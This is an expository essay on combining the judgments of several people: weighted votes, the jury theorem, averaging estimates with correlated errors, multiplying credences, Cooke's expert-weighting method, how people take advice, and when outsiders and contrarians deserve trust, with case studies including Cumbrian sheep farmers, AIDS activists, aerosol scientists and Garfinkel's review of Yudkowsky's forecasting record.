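Suppose several judges say whether a painting is a forgery. The odds are even to begin with, the judges' errors are independent, and each judge is as reliable about forgeries as about genuine paintings. The verdict of a judge who is right with probability *p* then has a likelihood ratio of *p*/(1 − *p*). Every "forgery" multiplies the odds by that judge's ratio, and every "genuine" divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each judge gets the weight

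log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

and the side with the larger total wins. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that no other rule is right more often.

A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time has a ratio of 9, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time has a ratio of 1.5. Five of the weaker judges together have a ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and six have about 11.4. So the stronger judge outweighs five weaker ones who all disagree with her, but not six. With five against her, the credence in her verdict should be 0.54, and with six it should be 0.44. (A judge who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because her verdict is evidence for the opposite one.)

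Weak judges can still improve a group that contains strong ones. Shapley and Grofman describe five people, two of whom are right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent. A simple majority is right 87.7 per cent of the time, less often than either strong judge alone, but the best weighted vote is right 92.7 per cent of the time. Under that vote, the two strong judges decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The weights needn't be exact, since 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 lead to the same decisions as the exact logarithmic weights.

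A judge's weight depends only on her own reliability, but her influence also depends on who else is in the group. If three judges are right 70, 60 and 55 per cent of the time, the best rule is to follow the first and ignore the other two, because their combined weight is less than hers. If the third improves to 65 per cent, the best rule becomes a simple majority vote, which is right 72 per cent of the time.

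### The jury theorem

When all the judges are equally reliable, they should have equal weights, and the best rule is a simple majority. The French mathematician Condorcet studied this case in 1785. His theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that people vote independently and that each has the same chance of being right, above one half. The majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

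A larger group may do worse if the new members are less able. If two judges who are right 60 per cent of the time join one who is right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy under a simple majority vote falls from 90 to 79 per cent. Logarithmic weights would prevent this loss, because the two newcomers couldn't outvote the better judge.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, point out a surprising consequence of assuming that jurors vote independently. If each juror is right 80 per cent of the time, ten unanimous votes for a claim support it exactly as strongly as 1,010 votes for it and 1,000 against, because opposing votes cancel. But an actual vote of 1,010 to 1,000 should cast doubt on the assumptions, because we would expect only about 400 of those jurors to be wrong, and at least 1,000 were.

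Independence often fails even when nobody copies anybody. A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another's votes, but they may all have believed the same lying witness. Suppose each juror has a 70 per cent chance of being right in nine cases out of ten, but only a 30 per cent chance in the tenth, where the evidence is misleading. One juror is then right in 66 per cent of all cases, and the majority of an 11-person jury in 84 per cent. Adding more jurors can't raise this above 90 per cent, because a huge jury will get almost every misleading case wrong.

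Errors can also be related in unusual ways. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is sure to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. For ordinary groups, they suggest sorting people into blocs whose members tend to err together, working out each bloc's verdict and reliability, and giving the blocs logarithmic weights. Goldman's guru and his blind followers would form a single bloc.

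### Estimates of a quantity

Two ecologists estimate how many deer live in a forest. Their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let their typical errors be *a* and *b*, where a typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The typical error of a plain average is then

√(*a*² + *b*²) ÷ 2

The typical error of the average is smaller than *a* as long as *b* is less than √3 (about 1.73) times *a*. If the better ecologist is typically wrong by 100 deer, averaging improves on her estimate as long as her colleague is typically wrong by less than 173. A worse judge can help because one person's overestimate often offsets the other's underestimate.

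Unequal weights do better still, and the best ones are inversely proportional to the squares of the typical errors (Martini and Sprenger 2015, *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*). With typical errors of 100 and 170, the better ecologist should get 74 per cent of the weight, which cuts the combined error from 99 to 86. Less precise weights also help. Martini and Sprenger report a proof by Klein and Sprenger that any weights between equal and best beat a plain average, so giving the better ecologist 60 per cent would still reduce the error.

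Shared errors make averaging less useful. If the two ecologists' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold of 1.73 falls to 1.30. Yaniv and colleagues (2011) divide an estimate into the truth, random error and constant bias. Averaging reduces only the random error, so a bias that both ecologists share remains in full. If both overlook deer in thick undergrowth, for example, their average will be too low.

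For a group of *J* equally accurate judges whose errors all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for the number of independent judges who would be equally useful:

effective number = *J* ÷ (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

| Number of judges | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
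| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

When experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts are worth little more than three independent ones. It can therefore be better to choose less accurate people who make different mistakes. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* finds that small groups should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, and large groups mostly of the type whose members' errors are least alike.

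Suppose specialists have typical errors of 100, with a correlation of 0.3 between one specialist's error and another's, and generalists have typical errors of 150, with a correlation of 0.05. The average of three specialists' estimates has a typical error of 73, compared with 91 for three generalists. But with a hundred people in each group, the typical error of the average is 55 for specialists and 37 for generalists.

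### Combining credences

A credence reflects how strong a person's evidence is, and two people with separate evidence have more evidence together than either has alone. Suppose two people watch a horse race, and each has a credence of 0.8 that Horse A won. Easwaran and colleagues think both should become more confident, like the two doctors who agreed about a dosage, whereas averaging would leave both at 0.8. Their rule is to multiply the odds. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so multiplying gives 16 to 1, a credence of about 0.94.

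Another fault of averaging is that the result can depend on the order in which people meet. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone with a credence of 0.3 meets one peer at 0.5 and another at 0.8. She averages her credence with each peer's in turn, and ends at 0.6 if she meets the peer at 0.5 first, or at 0.525 if she meets the other first. Multiplying the odds instead gives 0.63 in either order.

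In its simplest form, the multiplying rule treats 0.5 as the credence of someone with no evidence. That would be wrong for friends in Southern California who are planning a day at the beach and know that it is sunny there 80 per cent of the time. If they all report 0.8, they are only repeating what everyone knew, and nobody should become more confident. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the odds that the shared knowledge supports:

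new odds = first person's odds × second person's odds ÷ odds from shared knowledge

If two of the friends check unrelated forecasts and both arrive at 0.9, the new odds are 9 × 9 ÷ 4, or about 20 to 1, which is a credence of 0.95. Without dividing by 4, the credence would be 0.99.

*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes use the multiplying rule to resolve disagreements between experts. Take the two forecasters who put the chance of rain on Saturday at 70 and 30 per cent, and suppose it rains on 30 per cent of Saturdays at that time of year. The second forecaster has only reported the usual rate, so her data gave her no evidence either way. If the first used different data, the wedding planner should adopt 0.7 rather than the midpoint of 0.5. But if both studied the same charts, they have no separate evidence to combine. One of them has probably misread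 the charts, so the midpoint is a more sensible guess.

Like averaging, the multiplying rule double-counts opinions that people have already adjusted for one another. Two people at 0.6 who multiply their odds both move to 0.69. If a third person at 0.8 then multiplies her odds by both of their revised odds, she reaches 0.95, although the original opinions support only 0.9.

### Estimating the weights

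Setting the best weights requires knowing how accurate each adviser is. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, say that the assumption of full information about competence is often far from true. Errors in estimating competence can easily reduce accuracy by more than the weights improve it.

Suppose the two ecologists have typical errors of 100 and 120. The best weights would reduce the error of their combined estimate only slightly, from 78 with equal weights to 77. If their errors follow a normal distribution and someone judges them by five past estimates each, there is about a 35 per cent chance that the worse ecologist will have the better record. Even with twenty estimates each, the chance is about 21 per cent. Giving the worse ecologist 70 per cent of the weight would raise the combined error to 89.

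The risk of setting the weights badly increases with the number of judges, because there are more accuracies to estimate. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* gives this as one reason why simple averages perform so well compared with weighted ones. In *Combining Expert Forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) compared many weighting schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Some schemes beat the simple average for particular variables and periods, but none did so consistently.

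Picking a single adviser is riskier still. Suppose one adviser has a typical error of 100 and the other 250. The better adviser alone is clearly more accurate than the average of the two. But someone who isn't sure which adviser is better would have to pick the right one about 85 per cent of the time to get a lower average squared error than averaging gives.

A group without any records could let its members weight one another. In a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, which Martini and Sprenger discuss, all members divide their trust among themselves and the others, then repeatedly replace their estimates with weighted averages until they agree. Suppose Ivan gives himself and Petra half the weight each, while Petra gives herself 80 per cent and Ivan 20. If Ivan first estimates 100 deer and Petra 170, they end up agreeing on 150. Petra has more influence only because she trusts herself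 more than Ivan trusts himself, and she may not be the better judge. In the six workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, people broadly agreed on who would do well, but their ratings hardly predicted accuracy.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a method that tests experts before weighting them. Besides the questions of real interest, each expert answers calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. For every question, the expert should give a low, a middle and a high figure, so that she thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of being below the low figure, a 50 per cent chance of being below the middle one, and a 5 per cent chance of being above the high one.

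An expert's weight is the product of two scores. The first measures how well the true answers fit these percentages, and the second is higher for narrower ranges. Experts who score too low on the first get no weight.

With twenty calibration questions, about two of the true values should fall outside an expert's ranges. If one falls below, one falls above, and the other eighteen split 8 to 10 around her middle figures, she scores about 0.97 for fit. An overconfident expert with four values below her ranges, four above, and six inside them on each side of her middle figures scores only 0.006. Even if her narrower ranges made her other score twice the first expert's, she would get about 1 per cent of the two experts' combined weight. An expert's weight therefore depends mainly on whether she knows how uncertain she should be.

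The important test of weights is how they do on questions that weren't used to set them, since they should do well on the ones that were. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. When the researchers set the weights with 80 per cent of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights beat equal weights in 26.

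An earlier check, in Robert Clemen's *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), was less favourable. It left out one question at a time, and performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke objected that this kind of test is biased against his method. Leaving out a question on which an expert did badly raises her weight, and the test then applies that higher weight to the same question.

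Colson and Cooke's result is the stronger evidence, but performance weighting won on a score that combined fit with narrowness. On new questions, the performance-weighted ranges were much narrower than the equal-weighted ones but fitted the true answers less well. An engineer who mainly wants to avoid surprises could reasonably prefer equal weights.

### Small groups of good judges

A compromise is to use past accuracy only to decide whom to include, and then give the chosen people's estimates equal weight. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, tested this with simulations and 90 existing datasets. They ranked judges by a sign of ability, such as accuracy on a few recent questions, and averaged the estimates of the top five. These small groups were accurate in a wide range of conditions, while averaging everyone's estimates did badly in some conditions, as did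 following the single best judge.

Shared errors help explain why five people can be enough. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.3, the average of five judges is as accurate as that of 2.3 independent ones, and the average of fifty is as accurate as that of 3.2. Going from five to fifty therefore reduces the typical error of the average by only about 16 per cent. If the five best judges each have typical errors more than 16 per cent smaller than those of judges in the whole group, and their errors are no more correlated, their average is more accurate than everyone's. Using five people also limits the damage from including somebody whose good record was luck.

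### How people weigh advice

Psychologists study advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate, and then letting them revise their own. They measure how far each person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that two cities are 400 kilometres apart, hears 500 from an adviser and settles on 439 gives the advice a weight of 0.39. A meta-analysis of 129 samples with 17,296 participants found the same average weight. The true average may be somewhat lower, because some studies that found little use of advice appear to have gone unpublished. If the adviser is equally accurate and errs independently, the best weight is 0.5, so people favour their own opinions.

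Giving advice a weight of 0.39 loses little accuracy if everyone does it. When both people have typical errors of 100, the combined estimate has a typical error of 72, compared with 71 for equal weights. But 0.39 is an average, and the weights people use vary widely. If 39 per cent of people adopted the advice outright and the rest ignored it, the average weight would be the same, but the typical error would still be 100.

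*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, looks for differences in how people take advice across more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and people seldom adopted the advice completely. In some studies, though, people ignored advice more often than they compromised.

People give more weight to advisers they believe are good. The average weight was 0.48 when the description of the adviser suggested high-quality advice, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.32 when it suggested low quality, though the last two didn't reliably differ. When the description was neutral, the weight was 0.35 for questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 0.55 for more subjective or uncertain ones. The meta-analysis found no effect of age, gender or how individualistic a country's culture was,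 but it included few children or older people.

The bias does more harm when the adviser is more accurate than the listener. Suppose an expert's typical error is 50 and the listener's is 100. The listener should give the expert a weight of 0.8, which brings the combined error down to 45. With a weight of 0.48, the combined error is 57, worse than the 50 she would get by adopting the expert's estimate.

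It isn't clear why people favour their own estimates. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* finds that neither of two explanations adequately accounts for the bias: that people know their own reasons better than the adviser's, or that they think they are better judges. In its experiment, people often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining two other people's, although they got identical feedback about past accuracy. Someone deciding how far to follow an adviser could therefore try imagining that both estimates came from strangers. This would put her in the position of Oliver, who has only Adam's and Beatrice's opinions of the tree.

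## The non-specialist who is right

Suppose the wedding planner follows the forecaster who gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, and moves the party indoors. Saturday is dry, just as her uncle the farmer had said it would be, and he asks why she didn't listen to him. There are four separate questions here:

- Was his claim true?
- Did he have good reason for it?
- Should she have believed him at the time?
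- How far should she trust him next time?

The uncle was right about Saturday, but if he went by a dream, he had no good reason for his claim. If he had instead spent thirty years watching clouds break up over the hill behind his farm, and the planner couldn't have known how reliable that sign was, his confidence and her doubt were both reasonable. The dry day doesn't prove the forecaster wrong, since three in ten days with a 70 per cent chance of rain should stay dry.

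Sometimes it is hard even to tell whether the outsider was right. Yudkowsky sided with critics of the Bank of Japan. After the bank changed its policy, he took real growth of 2.3 per cent as confirmation, but a country's growth over a short period has many causes.

### What to believe at the time

Suppose 1,000 outsiders each make a claim that contradicts the expert consensus in a field, and 10 of the claims are true. A reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the true claims and 5 per cent of the false ones. She accepts 8 true claims and about 50 false ones, so only about 14 per cent of the claims she accepts are true.

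She is a good judge, 16 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one (0.80 ÷ 0.05), but the odds against each claim started at 99 to 1. Someone who reads an outsider's argument and finds it convincing is in the same position, and probably has worse judgment. He should think the claim much more likely than before, but still probably false.

The reviewer also rejects two true claims. The people who made them can later say, correctly, that they were right and nobody listened. But she rejects about 940 claims in all, so each has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being true, and her mistake about those two is reasonable.

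The starting figure of 1 in 100 is invented, and the real figure must vary widely across fields and kinds of claim. The table shows how three changes would affect the result.

| Situation | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|
| Original example | 14% |
| The claim also passes a cheap test, which 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones pass | 59% |
| The claim is about something the outsiders know at first hand, and 1 in 10 such claims is true | 64% |
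| The field has a known gap, and 1 in 20 claims about it is true | 46% |

A field might have a known gap if nobody has tested its theory under the conditions in question. That gap makes the experts' agreement weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that the outsider's alternative is correct.

A claim can also be worth testing before there is good reason to believe it. If a test costs £1,000 and a true claim would be worth £100,000, every claim the reviewer accepts is worth testing, even though about six in seven will fail.

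### After a correct prediction

How much one success should raise our trust in a contrarian depends on how rare real insight is and how often people succeed without it. Suppose 1 contrarian in 50 has insight and gets 60 per cent of long shots right, while the others get 5 per cent right. A contrarian with insight is then 12 times as likely to get a long shot right, so one success raises the probability that a contrarian has insight from 2 per cent to about 20 per cent.

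| Record | Chance of real insight | Chance that the next long shot is right |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions yet | 2% | 6% |
| One long shot, correct | 20% | 16% |
| Two independent long shots, both correct | 75% | 46% |

Someone whose long shots have succeeded twice can deserve far more trust than an ordinary contrarian, but their next one is still slightly more likely to fail than to succeed, so their record alone isn't enough reason to believe it.

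Each failure also counts against the contrarian, with a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42, so three failures cancel one success. A contrarian who is right about one long shot in four is no more likely to have insight than one who has never made a prediction.

People often hear only about the successes. Suppose 1,000 contrarians each make ten long-shot predictions. The 20 with insight will almost certainly all get at least two right, but so will about 84 of the others. If we know only that someone has been right twice, the chance that they have insight is about 19 per cent, not 75. *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* makes a similar point about a World Cup. If 10,000 pundits had tossed coins to predict eight matches, each would have had a 1 in 256 chance of getting them all right, and about 39 would have had perfect records.

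Two successes also count as separate evidence of competence only if they are independent. An economist who always expects prices to surge may correctly predict both high inflation and high interest rates from a single hunch. In business, one success can help cause the next, as a founder's second success may depend heavily on the money and contacts that came with the first. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2023), in *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders*, show that this dependence affects how much a success or failure reveals about competence.

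### Forecasters who called the surprises

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments, and forecasts of interest rates and inflation that the *Wall Street Journal* collected from professionals.

The forecasts ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005. According to Daily Speculations, a website about markets, the researchers measured how often each forecaster had made a similarly extreme prediction for each outcome more than 20 per cent above or below the average prediction. This rate had a correlation of 0.53 with the forecaster's average error, so people who had called more of the surprises tended to be less accurate overall.

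*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes an analyst who correctly predicted six unusual events, more than anyone else, but whose forecasts were wrong by an average of 41.5 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for the other experts. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the final period because he was one of the few to expect high inflation. He had visited a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

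Suppose 5 per cent of periods end in a surprise. A careful forecaster predicts a surprise only when she has strong evidence, which happens before 10 per cent of surprises and 0.5 per cent of ordinary outcomes. A reckless forecaster predicts one 30 per cent of the time, whatever the evidence. The careful forecaster's warnings are right about half the time, and the reckless forecaster's only one time in twenty. But the reckless forecaster correctly predicts three times as many surprises. So if the two kinds of forecaster are equally common, someone who predicted the latest surprise has a 75 per cent chance of being reckless.

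Fang gives the same explanation in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to signals predict them more often. The problem gets worse if we examine forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that always predicting disaster then becomes a worthwhile strategy.

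Daily Speculations objects that three years is a short period and that the correlation is partly built into the measure, because anyone who often strays far from the average will correctly predict more surprises and also make larger errors. Both objections are valid, but the second mostly restates Denrell and Fang's point that a count of bold successes largely measures boldness. We can infer much less from their result about someone who has made only a few bold predictions.

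Denrell also says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of insight. The 75 per cent figure above is higher because it rests on the assumptions that insight makes a long shot twelve times as likely to succeed and that there were no failures. If insight raised the success rate only from 5 to 10 per cent, two successes would raise the chance of insight from 2 to about 8 per cent. That is probably the more realistic assumption for inflation, because inflation is so hard to predict.

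### Contrarians with other correct views

A person's other opinions might also show whether to trust them. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Yudkowsky suggests that people who hold one unorthodox view are more likely to hold others. Some do so because they enjoy being unorthodox, and others because they are good at noticing when the establishment is wrong. To find the second group, he would ask thousands of educated people many disputed questions and a few with known answers. If the people who got the known answers right also tended to believe in, say, cold fusion, he would take cold fusion more seriously.

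Yudkowsky's main anchors are that there is no God, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, and that there could not be "zombies" physically identical to us but without consciousness. Other people reject all three. One commenter asked how someone who can't follow the mathematics could be sure of many-worlds when some physicists who can follow it disagree. Yudkowsky answered that an anchor has to be true but needn't be obvious.

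But somebody has to decide which answers are true. If Yudkowsky chooses them, the test mainly identifies people who agree with him, just as Ann's peers on abortion turned out to be people who shared her other moral views. Questions that events have since settled would be better test questions, because both sides could accept the answers.

Even good anchors might not help much. Yudkowsky notes that his three have more in common with one another than with dietary science, and someone who is good at abstract arguments can still be bad at judging evidence about food. People could also learn the approved answers without having the judgment that is supposed to lead to them. He knew of no survey of this kind. He writes that evidence about who holds a view "should be spice, not meat", and he prefers to examine the arguments themselves.

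### Sheep farmers

In May 1986, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. According to Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), scientists first said that the effects would be negligible, but in June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep, supposedly for three weeks, and then extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists had relied on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium. The caesium stayed available to plants in the acid peat of the hills, so lambs kept eating it.

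The farmers didn't discover this mistake. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the problem and had warned the government. But the farmers did know about sheep. When scientists tested whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce contamination, they fenced sheep into plots on the hillside. Farmers warned that animals used to roaming freely would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

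The farmers were right about the fences, and their warning came from long experience with sheep. The scientists should therefore have believed them, or at least checked with other farmers, which would have taken little effort. The episode also gave the scientists a reason to consult the farmers the next time they had a question about sheep.

This was a much weaker reason to trust the farmers about where the caesium had come from. Many of them blamed Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site, because the contamination was heaviest around it and the authorities had been secretive about a fire there in 1957. Scientists insisted that the mix of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from there and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers were right to distrust the scientists' certainty, but those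 who thought none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were wrong.

Wynne's evidence comes mainly from interviews after the crisis began, when people may remember their correct warnings better than their mistaken ones. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* reviews a book that took his study as a model. The reviewer found that the local people in the book had great difficulty understanding science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. Those findings don't count against the farmers' warning about fences, which took no knowledge of radioactivity.

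### AIDS activists

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes AIDS activists who began as outsiders, some of whom became experts. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film. After joining the group ACT UP in New York, he stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later considered him a sophisticated and important contributor.

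The activists' best-known argument was about the design of drug trials. Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they often excluded patients who had taken other drugs. Activists knew that desperate patients were lying to get into trials and then secretly taking other medicines. The strict rules therefore made some results less reliable. Activists persuaded researchers to admit a wider range of patients and to let them take other medicines during some trials.

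The activists knew first-hand how patients behaved, and they also had support within medicine. Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had described the dispute between strict and practical trials in 1983. So a researcher could take the activists seriously without opposing the whole profession.

Activists also got a hearing through protests, two of which drew more than 1,000 people, but a protest's success doesn't show that its demands are correct. Some leading activists later moved back towards stricter trials, as hopes of a quick cure faded and people disputed how much the existing drugs helped. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government institute responsible for AIDS research, said that some activists had no idea what they were talking about, while others were more brilliant than some of the scientists. It would have taken a technical conversation, rather than a check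 of credentials, to tell the two groups apart.

### Aerosol scientists

In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly through droplets that soon fall to the ground, and advised people to keep their distance and wash their hands. In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognise that the virus could also spread through smaller particles floating in indoor air. The organisation accepted this only gradually, and stated it clearly in its public advice in 2021.

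Many of the scientists were outsiders to infection control but specialized in how particles move through air. Medical guidance commonly treated anything wider than five thousandths of a millimetre as a droplet that would fall to the ground within a metre or two of its source. According to a standard physics formula, a water droplet of that size takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres in still air. Anyone who could do the calculation could see that something was wrong with the guidance.

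That calculation alone didn't show how often people caught the virus this way. Infection specialists reasonably objected that COVID-19 seemed to spread less easily than measles, a classic airborne disease, but airborne diseases needn't all be equally infectious. By July the authorities had good reason to take the possibility seriously, especially since opening windows is so easy.

The episode is a reason to consult aerosol scientists about the next respiratory virus, but not a reason to trust people just because they disagreed with the World Health Organization in 2020, since some of them thought the virus was harmless.

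### Outsiders who were wrong

The farmers, the activists and the aerosol scientists are well known partly because they turned out to be right. Outsiders whose warnings come to nothing rarely become case studies. Suppose people remember half of the ten outsiders who were right in the earlier example, and one in a hundred of the 990 who were wrong. They will remember five who were right and about ten who were wrong, so about a third of the outsiders they remember will have been right, compared with 1 per cent of all the outsiders.

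The AIDS epidemic also shows the harm of believing the wrong dissenters. While activists were improving drug trials, the virologist Peter Duesberg was denying that HIV causes AIDS. Around 2000, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took such doubts seriously, and his government delayed providing effective drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay had led to more than 330,000 deaths. Duesberg had better credentials than Harrington, just as Linus Pauling had better credentials than most critics of his claims about vitamin C.

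The outsiders who were right mostly made narrow claims about things they knew well, such as how hill sheep react to fences, what patients do during trials or how fast a droplet falls. Three cases can't establish a rule, especially when people remember them because they were successes. But even without these cases, we could expect such claims to do better, because the person making them has evidence that the field's experts may lack.

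### One person's record

The best way to avoid being misled by remembered successes is to check all of a person's predictions. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel did something like this for Yudkowsky, whose view that AI was very likely to kill everyone had greatly influenced some readers. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the early arguments. But he also pointed to several dramatic predictions that seemed overconfident. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to cause a catastrophe. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

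Garfinkel used the examples that came to mind rather than checking the whole record, and he described them as cherry-picked. A list made up mostly of failures can mislead as badly as a list of successes. After reading the replies, he said that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he might drop one, about a technical argument.

One critic replied that people who do original work will have mixed records, and that many people have clean records only because they never made a big claim. The critic also thought that a pioneer is mainly useful for showing which ideas to take seriously, not for supplying exact probabilities. A check like Garfinkel's also favours people who publish cautious opinions, already adjusted for what others think, over people who report their own impressions.

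Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker doesn't by itself mean that someone's credences deserve extra weight. The first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have been early only because they were overconfident. Garfinkel seems right about credences, but the critic also seems right that original thinkers deserve attention. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read his arguments, but a weaker reason to adopt his probabilities.

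The critic also pointed out that the effective altruism community, to which many of these readers belonged, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. That shift is some evidence for his views, but it is weaker than independent agreement because many of those people had learned the arguments from him.

Todd compared forecasts and found that AI has advanced faster since 2022 than almost everyone predicted. This favours people who expected powerful AI soon, and Yudkowsky deserves some credit to the extent that he was one of them. It is much weaker evidence about whether such systems will kill everyone. Someone who expects a catastrophe only once AI is far more capable, and someone who expects none at all, would both have predicted that people would still be here in 2026, so the fact that they are is almost no evidence for one view over the other. A fair check today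 would score all of Yudkowsky's dated predictions, including the correct ones, alongside other people's forecasts on the same questions.
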